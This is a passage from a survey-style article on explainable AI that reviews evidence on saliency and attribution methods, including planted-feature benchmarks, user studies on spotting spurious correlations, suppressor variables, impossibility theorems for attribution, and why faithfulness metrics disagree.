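| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.55 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.55 |

These results conflict with the randomisation tests, which the gradient and Grad-CAM passed and guided backpropagation failed. Arras and colleagues suspect that randomisation tests are too far removed from the prediction task to rank methods well. But the benchmark also tests something different from those tests. It checks whether a map finds the right object, not whether the map explains why the network gave one answer rather than another.

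The version of LRP that did best used the positive-only rule in every hidden layer. That rule gave practically the same map for a cat and a spaniel, but the two results are compatible. The network receives the question together with the picture, so its internal activations already depend on which object the question is about. A method could use those activations to find the sphere and still return the same map for the right answer and a wrong one.

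Grad-CAM's low score is partly due to its coarse maps, since on large objects its rank accuracy equals that of the gradient.

The scores also depend on each method's settings. Arras and colleagues chose the settings that scored best on the benchmark, which nobody can do for an ordinary network. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients would have scored 0.27 on both measures. With the usual recommended settings, SmoothGrad would have scored at least 0.10 lower in mass accuracy. Samek also helped to introduce LRP, the method that ranked first.

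Arras and colleagues inferred from the design of the task that the network relied on the object each question was about. To check this, they repeated the evaluation with only questions about colour, because nothing else in the scene reveals an object's colour. The scores of the best methods hardly changed. However, this check uses the attributions to justify the same outlines used to evaluate them. A more direct check would have been to redraw each scene with one object in a new colour and see whether the answer changed.

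Their assumption is probably close to the truth for the colour questions, but the network may also need the other objects to identify the tiny cyan sphere. Integrated Gradients put 97% of its attribution on objects of some kind, so most of the attribution that missed the right object fell on other objects, and some of it may have been correct.

### Do the maps help people find a flaw?

In their 2020 study of birds and dogs, Adebayo and colleagues used SSIM to compare each method's maps with two references. The first was a mask that gave equal weight to the whole background. VarGrad scored 0.075 against this mask, one of the two lowest results among 15 methods. The second reference was the same mask weighted by the method's own map of the background without an animal. VarGrad scored 0.98 against it, the highest result. This second comparison is partly circular, since an edge detector would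 also produce nearly the same map of the background with and without the animal.

They then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. The participants saw pictures, predictions and maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each classifier for sale. With gradient maps, the median rating was 4 for a normal classifier and 2 for one that relied on the background, though some participants still recommended the second. They firmly rejected classifiers trained on wrong labels or with partly random weights, but mostly because they could see that the predictions were wrong.

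The participants in that study knew a lot about what a dog classifier should look at. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked what happens when a user doesn't suspect the flaw. They cite a real hip-fracture detection network that relied on which scanner had taken the X-ray.

The researchers added a hospital tag to hand X-rays of children before puberty and trained networks to estimate bone age. To check whether a network relied on the tag, they added it to X-rays that the network had put in other classes and counted how many moved to the pre-puberty class. They called a network "spurious" if more than 85% moved, and "normal" if fewer than 10% moved for every class and every planted signal. They did the same for dog breeds.

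Both kinds of network can process the same tagged pictures, so we can check whether the maps distinguish the two kinds of network. The table gives the SSIM between each map and an ideal map that highlights only the tag.

| Method | X-rays, network uses tag | X-rays, normal network | Dogs, network uses tag | Dogs, normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
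| Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On the dog pictures, the gradient map resembled the tag more closely when the network didn't rely on it. Someone who saw the tag highlighted would therefore have little reason to conclude that the network was using it. The check counted only changed decisions and would have missed smaller changes in the score, so the normal networks may not have ignored the tag completely. But this is unlikely to explain values so close to those of networks that the tag controlled.

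The user's problem is worse if none of the pictures contains the tag. Adebayo and colleagues compared maps of untagged X-rays from normal and spurious networks and concluded that the methods wouldn't alert a user to the flaw. The SSIM between the two networks' maps was 0.75 for guided backpropagation, so those maps hardly differed. It was between 0.35 and 0.39 for the other three methods, which Adebayo and colleagues describe as weak similarity. These maps did differ, but any two noisy maps might differ as much. Comparing maps from two normal networks would help to show whether that is the case. In any case, a user normally has only one network, so can't make such comparisons. A map of an untagged X-ray can also be perfectly faithful without revealing anything about the tag, because the picture has no tag to highlight.

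Their second user study had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. Some of them were warned about possible shortcuts and others weren't. The study also included TCAV, which measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user has chosen, such as stripes. These are the median ratings for the flawed classifier, from 1 to 5:

| Explanation | No warning | Warning |
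|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training examples | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, explanations lowered the median by one point, but no group clearly rejected the classifier. With a warning, only the TCAV group clearly rejected it. Explanations seem to have made people somewhat more cautious without showing them what was wrong.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) presents a more hopeful view, arguing that some post-hoc explanations may be able to detect unknown spurious correlations. It also proposes a way to compare different types of explanation on this task. A measurable difference between explanations could be useful for automatic checks, but people would still have to work out what the difference means.

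### Suppressor variables

A feature can also matter to a model without predicting the label. Suppose z is the signal that determines the label and η is unrelated noise. The model receives two features:

x1 = z + η and x2 = η

The best model is f(x1, x2) = x1 − x2, which recovers z exactly. Here x2 is a suppressor variable. It carries no information about the label by itself, but the model needs it to remove the noise from x1. For example, x1 could be the brightness of a suspicious spot on a scan, and x2 the brightness of an empty corner, which depends only on the lamp.

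If z = 1 and η = 3, the input is (4, 3) and the score is 1. The gradient is (1, −1). With the baseline (0, 0), gradient times input and Integrated Gradients both give (4, −3), so x2 gets a large negative attribution.

Wilming and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived formulas for what popular methods return on a two-feature problem of this kind. Several of these methods always give the suppressor a nonzero score when the features are correlated. The suppressor's weight can be more than twice as large in magnitude as the informative feature's. For example, if x2 records only 40% of the noise, the best model is x1 − 2.5 × x2. An earlier paper, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), studied a larger version of the problem with 64 features.

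Wilming and colleagues use the example to challenge faithfulness metrics, which many researchers treat as a substitute for correctness. A doctor who sees −3 beside the empty corner might think the corner contains evidence against the disease. A biologist who uses attributions to look for genes related to a disease could waste years on a suppressor.

The reply is that the model does use x2. Setting x2 to 0 raises the score from 1 to 4, as the attribution of −3 predicts. An attribution of 0 would wrongly predict no change, and would hide that the model fails if something covers the corner of the scan. Conditional Shapley values also give x2 a nonzero attribution. They are (1.5, −0.5) if z and η are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and equal variance.

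The reply seems right about faithfulness. The doctor mistakes a statement about the model for a statement about the disease, which is a problem of alignment in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense. A benchmark that counts any credit for x2 as an error measures whether attributions find features associated with the label, and that association is a property of the data.

Suppressors also complicate the design of planted-feature tests, because a feature that is independent of the label can still make a model more accurate, as x2 makes this one perfectly accurate. Zhou and colleagues propose that methods that look for contributions to performance should give no attribution to features independent of the label. They reason that relying on such features can only make a network less accurate, which is true of their example, a white border added to random pictures, but not of x2.

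### From planted features to ordinary networks

Planted features are usually easy to learn, confined to a known region and almost perfectly predictive. An ordinary network may instead combine thousands of weak, partly redundant cues, and nobody knows which ones it uses. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) warns that current evaluations might not transfer to real-world debugging. *AttributionLab* (2023) acknowledges that its fully synthetic setting may look primitive beside real datasets and networks, but defends it as a controlled way to examine methods before deployment.

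Results didn't carry over reliably from one planted feature to another. SHAP, for example, followed watermarks much better than other alterations. Results also varied between models, and the best method for BERT was among the worst for the LSTM. The networks tested were image and text classifiers far smaller than the language models in wide use in 2026, and Bastings and colleagues caution that a different size or depth could change the results. There is therefore little reason to expect a ranking of methods from any of these benchmarks to hold for a new network.

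A failed test is easier to interpret than a passed one. If a method misses a feature that a network must be using, its failure to highlight other features in similar networks is poor evidence that they don't matter. Passing shows that the method can find one kind of feature under favourable conditions.

Zhou and colleagues recommend a dry run for this reason. Before using a method on the real network, developers train a similar network on their own data with a planted feature and check that the method finds it. A hospital worried about tags on X-rays could plant tags of various sizes and see which ones show up in the maps. It should also run the method on a network that doesn't use the tags, since the maps in the 2022 study often highlighted tags even when the network wasn't using them. The dry run helps only with flaws that someone has thought of. If the suspected flaw is a visible tag,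 the hospital could skip the map, add the tag to some X-rays and count how many diagnoses change.

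## How much does an explanation tell us about the model?

An explanation method can return the same explanation for many different models. For example, Integrated Gradients gave (1/2, 1/2, 0) for the OR network at (1, 1, 1) with an all-zero baseline. It gives the same attribution for the average (x1 + x2)/2 and for an AND network, ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), which needs both features to be on. Shapley values also give this attribution for all three models. All three have a score of 1 at this input, but if x1 is changed to 0, the OR network's score stays at 1, the average falls to 1/2, and the AND network's score falls to 0.

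When several models have the same explanation, a reader who sees only the explanation can't tell which model produced it. The reader can infer from E(M, λ) only the properties that M shares with every other model that has the same explanation.

### The same attribution with opposite slopes

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, study attribution methods that meet two conditions:

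- Completeness, as described earlier, except that the baseline can also be a whole distribution, in which case its average score counts.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone.

Integrated Gradients and SHAP meet both. When a model has only one feature, t, completeness means the attribution must equal the score at the input minus the score at the baseline. The table uses a baseline of 0 and an input of 1.

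| Model | Score at 0 | Score at 1 | Attribution | Slope at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | 0 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| 4t − 3t² | 0 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| The larger of t and 1 − t | 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 |

The models t and 4t − 3t² both get an attribution of 1, but a small increase in t raises the score of the first and lowers the score of the second. So a positive attribution doesn't mean increasing the feature will increase the score. The model in the last row is identical to t above 1/2, yet its attribution is 0, so a zero doesn't mean the feature has no effect. The same problem occurs in larger models because, by linearity, adding functions of other features leaves the attribution of t unchanged.

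Bilodeau and colleagues state the general result as a hypothesis test. Suppose a reader wants to decide between two claims about what happens when a feature changes by up to δ, such as "the score rises" and "the score falls". The reader sees the attribution φ and applies some rule h(φ), which gives the probability of choosing "falls". The rule has two measures of quality:

specificity = lowest value of 1 − h(φ) over all models where the score rises

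sensitivity = lowest value of h(φ) over all models where the score falls

The theorem is that, for any complete and linear method and any rule, specificity is at most 1 − sensitivity. A coin flip gets 0.5 on both measures, and always answering "falls" gets 0 on one and 1 on the other, so guessing already reaches this limit.

The proof needs only one pair of models with the same attribution and opposite behaviour, such as t and 4t − 3t². The rule receives the same φ for both, so it chooses "falls" with the same probability for both. Its specificity is at most 1 − h(φ) and its sensitivity is at most h(φ), so their sum is at most 1. Bilodeau and colleagues construct such a pair for any input and any two local behaviours by keeping the behaviour near the input fixed and changing the function elsewhere until the attribution reaches the desired value.

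This construction requires part of the baseline to lie outside the neighbourhood of the input. It also requires a model class flexible enough to bend in this way, such as ReLU networks of moderate size. Linear models are not flexible enough. A linear model's attribution is its coefficient times the distance from the baseline, so the reader can work out the slope.

One of the paper's examples fits the theorem poorly. Liu and colleagues (2021) studied cancer trials and concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero had no effect on patients' measured survival benefit. The theorem requires features with more than a few possible values, but a trial either applies a criterion or doesn't. Inferring no effect from a Shapley value near zero is still unsafe, though. For example, a model of XOR scores 1 when exactly one of two features is on, and 0 otherwise. At (1, 1), with the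 baseline (0, 0), both Shapley values are 0, because turning a feature on raises the score by 1 if the other is off and lowers it by 1 if the other is on. Yet switching off either feature at (1, 1) changes the score from 0 to 1.

### Do trained networks behave like the worst case?

The theorem concerns the model on which each rule does worst, and training might never produce that model. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also consider averages over a simple family, ax² − x and its higher powers, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution and the input is 1. For ax² − x and a baseline distribution with mean 0 and mean square 0.6, the slope at the input is 2a − 1 and the attribution is 0.4a − 1. These have opposite signs when a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens about 30% of the time.

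According to their proposition, the sign is wrong at least a quarter of the time for a range of baselines, but the proposition is missing a condition on the baseline's mean. A baseline fixed at 0.8 meets the stated conditions, yet the signs differ only about 2% of the time.

The experiments are more relevant to ordinary use. Bilodeau and colleagues used five tabular datasets, including credit approvals and wine origins, and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each and explained 20 test inputs per network. To find the right answers, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and ran the network on the altered inputs. They then checked whether attributions could answer two questions:

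- Recourse: would raising this feature increase the score more than lowering it?
- Sensitivity: does the score vary more with this feature than with 80% of the others?

SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. On tabular data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks for these datasets were simple enough for local slopes to be a good guide. On images, all the methods performed close to the level of guessing.

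The image results are harder to interpret because each feature was a single pixel, whereas people look at regions of a heat map. The gradient also did surprisingly badly, since it should predict the effect of a small change to one pixel well. Rounding may have contributed, because Bilodeau and colleagues report that the output stopped changing when they made the range small enough.

They count the gradient as a theoretical exception to their negative results. It can reliably detect whether the score is sensitive to a sufficiently small change, while complete and linear methods still depend on a baseline that may be far away. But how small the change must be depends on the model. Their proposition fixes one distance for a whole class of models, which can't work for all differentiable functions, because a function can be flat at the input and steep right beside it.

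### When an explanation narrows down the possible models

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, extend the negative results to gradients and other methods. They assume that the reader knows some class of functions F that contains the model, such as all decision trees of a certain depth. (A decision tree reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions about the features, and its depth is the largest number of questions it asks.) The reader learns the prediction for an input x₀ and then the explanation. This defines two sets:

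- F_predict contains the functions in F that make the same prediction at x₀.
- F_explain contains the functions in F_predict that also have the same explanation at x₀.

An explanation is non-trivial if it rules out at least one function, so that F_explain is smaller than F_predict. It is informative if F_explain is also less complex, as measured by Rademacher complexity:

complexity = average of [the largest value of (1/n) × Σ σᵢ g(xᵢ) over all g in the set]

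The average is over n random inputs xᵢ and random labels σᵢ, each +1 or −1. A set of functions has high complexity if, for almost any choice of labels, one of its functions matches them. An informative explanation therefore narrows down what the model can do on other inputs.

An explanation that only repeats the prediction is trivial, because every function in F_predict has the same explanation. For a linear model, the gradient and the prediction together determine the whole function. For a decision tree of depth three, the gradient is almost always zero, because the tree's output is constant between its boundaries. A zero gradient rules out only the trees with a boundary exactly at x₀, so this explanation is non-trivial but not informative.

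| Explanation | Not informative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions with values from −1 to 1; all polynomials with values in that range | Functions with bounded slopes that change at a bounded rate; polynomials with bounded degree and coefficients |
| Interventional SHAP | Decision trees of any depth | Decision trees of limited depth |
| Anchor with some exceptions | Decision trees of any depth | Decision trees of limited depth |
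| Anchor with no exceptions | | Decision trees of any depth |
| Some input with a different label | Decision trees of any depth; all continuous functions | Decision trees of limited depth |
| The closest input with a different label | | Decision trees of any depth; all continuous functions |

The gradient fails on large classes because we can give a function any slope at x₀ by changing its values only very close to x₀. SHAP needs a different proof because it averages over much more of the input space. SHAP values at x₀ depend only on the model's average output and on inputs that share at least one feature value with x₀. A deep tree can fit random labels in tiny regions that avoid those inputs and still have the required SHAP values.

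The explanations that work for every class in the table cover a whole region. If the closest input with a different label is at distance r from x₀, every input closer than r has the same label as x₀. Software usually searches for any nearby input with a different label, which doesn't guarantee this.

A guarantee that the explanation is stable also gives the reader information about the model. Suppose the developer guarantees that the gradient changes by at most 6 per unit of distance around the input. For the model 4t − 3t², the score at t = 1 is 1 and the slope is −2, so a reader given these values predicts a score of 1.2 at t = 0.9. The guarantee limits the error to ½ × 6 × 0.1² = 0.03, and the actual score is 1.17. Without the guarantee, the slope at 1 puts no limit on the score at 0.9.

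Günther and colleagues conclude that nobody can deduce "any tangible information" from current local explanations unless a developer vouches for simplicity or stability. They doubt that such explanations could satisfy the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act.

This goes further than the theorems. Suppose a bank truthfully tells a rejected applicant that it would have approved the loan if their income had been £40,000 and everything else had been the same. This is exactly what the applicant wanted to know, but it counts as uninformative for decision trees of any depth because it concerns a single point, where random test inputs almost never land.

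The positive results can also be weaker than they sound, because any reduction in complexity counts, however small. The proof for SHAP on trees of depth K uses at least 2ᴷ random inputs, which is more than 10¹⁵ for a depth of 50. Günther and colleagues acknowledge that they don't measure the amount of information. They also anticipate the objection that a local explanation need only account for one decision, and reply that a method can't be judged on isolated explanations. That is a fair point about judging methods, but the applicant may still have learned something from a single explanation.

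Günther and colleagues argue that any number of uninformative explanations is still uninformative, so collecting more of them doesn't avoid the negative results. But it can help people check whether a provider's explanations are honest. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) considers an outside auditor or a group of users who pool decisions and explanations and check them for basic consistency, and it proves upper and lower bounds on how many queries this takes. Such checks matter because developers can build models that behave harmfully but have harmless-looking explanations.

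### The same probabilities with different gradients

Conversely, models that make identical predictions can get different explanations. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Adding the same function g(x) to every logit therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged but adds ∇g to every logit's gradient. Since g can be any function, the gradients can become anything.

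For example, suppose a classifier's logit for "cat" is x1 and its logit for "dog" is 0. A second classifier adds 10 × x2 to both logits.

| | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Logit for "cat" | x1 | x1 + 10 × x2 |
| Logit for "dog" | 0 | 10 × x2 |
| Gradient of the "cat" logit | (1, 0) | (1, 10) |
| Gradient of "cat" minus "dog" | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

A saliency map of the second classifier's "cat" logit would mostly highlight x2, which has no effect on any probability. The map is correct about the logit, but most readers want to know why the classifier chose "cat". *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) notes that two training runs of the same network could differ in this way.

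If logit gradients can be arbitrary, it is puzzling that they often highlight sensible parts of an image. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a logit also acts as an implicit estimate of how typical an image is of its class, and that its gradient would look sensible when this estimate roughly matches real images. To test this, they trained an image classifier to improve the match. Its gradients became more structured and did better as explanations, while making the match worse had the opposite effect. Improving the match also lowered accuracy from 78.0% to 72.2% in their main setup. On this view, a clear gradient map may show what the network treats as typical of a cat without showing how it tells cats from dogs.

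Srinivas and Fleuret recommend that perturbation tests measure changes in probability or accuracy instead of logits. Probabilities have their own drawback, because they barely change when a network is almost certain. The difference between two logits avoids both problems, but the user has to choose which class to compare with.

### What queries and attributions can settle

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on enough altered inputs to find out. They prove a guarantee for deciding whether a feature has no effect within a distance δ or changes the score by at least ε somewhere. If the model's slope never exceeds L, then n random queries always recognise a feature with no effect, and they detect one that matters with probability

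1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

This works because the score can't jump, so if it changes by ε at one point, it must also change at nearby points. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries detect the effect 92% of the time. But the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten features, such as the ten pixels of a small watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues need about 20,000 queries to detect the effect more than 90% of the time. Testing the ten features separately would take far fewer queries but could miss effects that appear only when several change at once.

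The guarantee also depends on a known limit on the slope, similar to the stability that Günther and colleagues require. The user must be able to run the model, which a rejected loan applicant usually can't do. Someone who can run the model doesn't need the guarantee to check a specific change, because a single query shows its effect.

Attributions are correct answers to some narrower questions. Sarpong and Commey list the questions behind each method's choices, such as "Compared to what?" for a baseline and "Which neighbourhood is local?" for LIME. For the model 4t − 3t², the gradient of −2 correctly gives the rate of change at t = 1, and the Integrated Gradients attribution of 1 correctly gives the total change in output from the baseline.

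When a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a feature's Integrated Gradients attribution equals how much the score would fall if that feature were reset to its baseline value. Among the OR, average and AND models, this is true only for the average. A reader who knows that the model is additive can therefore infer much more from the same numbers. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist so that studies report the assumptions behind their attributions.

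### From the model to the world

Scientists often explain a model in order to learn about whatever it predicts, such as a disease. Oh and Jin argue that even a faithful explanation of a reliable model isn't enough to justify a claim about how the disease works. A model is reliable if its predictions match real outcomes. Neither reliability nor faithfulness requires the model to reach its predictions in the way that nature produces the outcomes.

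One of their examples is a study by DeGrave and colleagues (2021) of networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Saliency maps highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body. Swapping these markers between positive and negative images changed the output much more than swapping random patches, so the maps had correctly identified a feature the networks used. The markers predicted the diagnosis because the positive and negative images came from different sources. The networks lost about half their performance in new hospitals.

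Testing in more hospitals exposes this kind of shortcut, but not a shortcut that works in every hospital. Suppose sick patients always lie differently on the X-ray table. A network that detects their position would then pass every test on ordinary patients, just like a network that detects the disease. Telling the two networks apart requires an X-ray of a sick patient positioned like a healthy one, or an X-ray altered to look like that. Someone has to know enough about the disease to look for such a case.

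Oh and Jin think the gap would remain even if a model matched the phenomenon on every possible input. The one-unit and two-unit OR networks compute the same outputs on inputs of 0 and 1 by different steps. If nature worked like one of them, a scientist who had trained the other could have perfect predictions and a perfectly faithful explanation of that network, and still be wrong about nature's mechanism. Building causal knowledge into the model's design can help, but that knowledge comes from the scientist's assumptions, not from the explanation.

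The argument is convincing for claims about mechanisms, but less so for claims about what would happen if someone changed an input, which Oh and Jin also count as claims about structure. If a model correctly predicts the results of randomised experiments on a drug, its reliability is already evidence about the drug's effects, even if its internal steps are nothing like the body's.

Suppressor variables are another example of this gap between model and world. According to *Explainable AI needs formalization*, many popular methods assign importance to them.

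Oh and Jin accept that explanations can suggest hypotheses. If a network relies on an unfamiliar region of a scan, researchers can compare that finding with existing theory or test it experimentally. Oh and Jin argue that even calling the finding a candidate hypothesis requires some outside support, because otherwise researchers can't tell a real clue from an accident of the training data.

### Can they still be useful in medicine?

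*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that explanations can help doctors without reproducing the model's reasoning. Hatherley and colleagues point out that human experts also give explanations that don't match how they reached their judgments, and people rely on them anyway. The comparison has limits, since a patient can ask a doctor further questions, but it does show that an explanation doesn't have to match the reasoning exactly to be useful.

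Hatherley and colleagues' main evidence is an experiment by Senoner and colleagues (2024), in which radiologists used an AI system to look for lung lesions. The radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when they saw heat maps as well as the system's predictions. With the heat maps, they were also more likely to follow the system when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong. Hatherley and colleagues also cite Wang and Yin (2021), who found that some explanations helped people predict how changes in the input would affect a model's output.

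The radiology result is good evidence that the maps were useful, but not that they were faithful. A map could help by drawing attention to a suspicious spot, even if that spot didn't determine the system's answer. Comparing the maps with equally tidy ones from a different network would help separate these effects. Wang and Yin's result is closer to a test of faithfulness, because people who can predict a model's responses have learned something about it.

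Hatherley and colleagues cite other studies which found that explanations increased people's reliance on automated advice or made human-AI teams perform worse. They suggest having doctors make their own judgment before seeing the system's recommendation, and telling them how the system was designed and where it tends to fail. This seems sensible, though it means the explanation supplies only part of the justification for a decision.

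An attribution map alone may tell us little about a network. *Signal or noise?* reports that maps for networks trained on the same heart recordings with different random seeds had an average correlation of only 0.52. All the networks performed well, but they may have relied on different features, so the variation doesn't prove that any map was unfaithful. A single map is also ambiguous. If it highlights the T-wave, the part of a heartbeat's trace where the heart muscle recovers, the network may have responded to the wave's height, shape or timing. A cardiologist can measure all three, but would have to alter them one at a time and rerun the network to find out which one it used.

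## Why do faithfulness tests disagree, and how can one choose between them?

Faithfulness metrics can give opposite results for the same explanation, even for the OR network. At (1, 1, 1), the rationale {x1} has perfect sufficiency but no comprehensiveness. Infidelity rankings can also reverse depending on how the tester removes features. The gradient does better than Integrated Gradients when the tester removes one feature at a time, but worse when x1 and x2 are removed together.

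Shanklin and colleagues call two metrics rank-non-equivalent if, for some model and input, they strictly rank two explanations in opposite orders. The two versions of infidelity meet this definition. The OR network doesn't show that sufficiency and comprehensiveness do, because {x1, x2} has the best possible value on both.

Shanklin and colleagues therefore build a model with four on/off features. The score is 20 when all four are on, and switching off just one lowers it by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. The sufficiency and comprehensiveness tests use an attribution's top two features as the rationale.

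| Attribution | Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each metric ranks a different attribution first. The first attribution gives the exact effect of removing each feature on its own, so its infidelity is 0, but features 1 and 2 by themselves produce a score of only 1. Switching a feature on never lowers the model's score, so the model isn't especially strange.

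### How often do metrics disagree in practice?

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) tested metrics on a convolutional network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. They compared the gradient, gradient times input, a version of SHAP, and deep Taylor decomposition, which returns only positive values. They also included an edge detector, which ignores the network.

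They computed the AOPC twice, once removing the most important pixels first and once removing the least important first. In the second test, a good ranking keeps the score high for as long as possible. When the most important pixels went first, gradient times input ranked top if the average colour replaced each pixel, and SHAP ranked top if random colours did. When the least important went first, the order reversed, with gradient times input last and the edge detector first.

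Tomsett and colleagues suggest two reasons. An edge detector ranks large areas of uniform colour lowest, and replacing them with the average colour removes little information. Gradient times input and SHAP return negative as well as positive values, and the second version removes the pixels with the most negative values first. Both methods did worse than random on this test overall, but better than random on the 1,600 images where the network was at most 80% confident, so the result depended on the network's confidence as well as on the maps.

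Tomsett and colleagues also checked whether each metric ranked the methods consistently across images, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for random ones. The highest value was 0.48, or 0.37 without the edge detector, both below the common reliability threshold of 0.65. They conclude that an average ranking is a poor guide to which map will be best for a new image.

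That conclusion is sound, but a low alpha doesn't show that the metric is at fault, because the best method can differ between inputs. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) reuses this test but describes the same ranking on every image as the ideal. On the OR network, if the tester removes one feature at a time, gradient times input has lower infidelity than Integrated Gradients at (1, 1, 1) and higher infidelity at (0.8, 0.4, 1), and both rankings are correct. At the second input, removing x1 lowers the score by 0.6 and removing x2 lowers it by 0.2. Integrated Gradients gives about (0.67, 0.33, 0) there, while gradient times input still gives (0, 0, 0).

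Tomsett and colleagues' comparison between metrics is also harder to interpret than it looks. For SHAP, the two versions of the AOPC had a correlation of 0.77 across images. A high AOPC is good in one version and bad in the other, so unless they reversed a sign without saying so, SHAP tended to do well on one test for the images where it did badly on the other. A likely reason is that the model's score drops easily for some images whichever pixels one removes, so the AOPC would partly measure the image rather than just the explanation.

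They used only one network and say their results show that metrics can be unreliable, not that they always are. In *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023) also found limitations in both the models and the metrics for graph neural networks, which process networks of connected items such as molecules. Shanklin and colleagues cite later work by Azzolin and colleagues (2025), who recommend choosing a metric's settings for each task and question whether faithfulness is "a sensible design goal" for such networks at all.

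*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) compares two pass-or-fail metrics on natural-language explanations written by language models. On commonsense questions, the metrics disagreed on 36% to 54% of the explanations, depending on the model, with an average of 48%. Two coin flips would disagree half the time. The disagreement expected by chance for these metrics depends on how often each one passes an explanation, but they clearly don't agree closely.

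Some researchers have tried to find out which metrics deserve more trust. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) defines a metric's diagnosticity:

diagnosticity = P(the metric prefers u to v, given that u is more faithful than v)

Nobody knows in general which of two explanations is more faithful, so *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) tests metrics by how well they distinguish real methods' explanations from random ones. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness did better than the other metrics on this test. But the test is only a minimal requirement, because two metrics could both pass it perfectly and still disagree about every pair of real methods. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can themselves give opposite rankings.

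*A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (2024) instead compares each metric with an explanation's "real fidelity", using a model for which this is known. Shanklin and colleagues quote its conclusion that the metrics "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". Checking metrics against a known answer is a stronger test than using random explanations. However, someone still has to define real fidelity, and for the OR network at (1, 1, 1), that definition would determine whether (0, 0, 0) or (1/2, 1/2, 0) is the right answer.

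### Three choices inside a metric

Shanklin and colleagues describe a metric as three choices:

faithfulness of e = A[ℓ(s(x), s(x′))] over comparison inputs x′ drawn from ν

Here e is the explanation and s is the model's score. The distribution ν determines which altered inputs x′ to compare with the original input x. The assessment rule ℓ determines which model responses count in the explanation's favour. The aggregation rule A combines the results, usually by averaging. The explanation can affect the comparisons, the assessment or both.

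They rewrite eight metrics in this form without changing how each one ranks explanations, and sort the metrics into three groups. The two prediction-gap metrics in the table add random noise to features instead of removing them.

| Group | Metric | What the tester alters | Good result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | Infidelity | Random perturbations | Predicted changes match actual ones |
| Correspondence | Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of equal size | Attribution sums rise and fall with the actual changes |
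| Dependence | Comprehensiveness | The rationale | The score falls |
| Dependence | AOPC | The top features, in growing numbers | The score falls |
| Dependence | Prediction gap on important features | The top features | The score changes in either direction |
| Retained support and invariance | Sufficiency | Everything except the rationale | The score stays high |
| Retained support and invariance | Insertion | Everything except the top features, which return in growing numbers | The score is high |
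| Retained support and invariance | Prediction gap on unimportant features | Everything except the top features | The score barely changes |

This makes it easier to find the source of a disagreement. The two versions of infidelity at the start of this section differ only in their comparisons, as do comprehensiveness and AOPC. AOPC and the prediction gap on important features differ in both their comparisons and their assessments. If altering the top feature raises the model's score from 0.6 to 0.9, the change counts against the explanation under AOPC but in its favour under the prediction gap.

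### One requirement or several?

Faithfulness metrics could disagree for three reasons. Researchers might have rival concepts of faithfulness, as people have rival concepts of fairness. They might share one concept but apply it to different claims about the model. Or they might be trying to measure the same quantity but making different errors. Shanklin and colleagues argue for the second reason. They say a faithful explanation must be accurate, but accuracy can only be judged against a definite claim, and attributions and rationales don't come with one. For example, a reader can take the rationale {x1} to mean that the score depends on x1, which is false at (1, 1, 1), or that x1 is enough for the score, which is true.

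The OR network is evidence for them and against the third reading. Its scores are exact, so measurement error can't explain why the two versions of infidelity rank the attributions differently.

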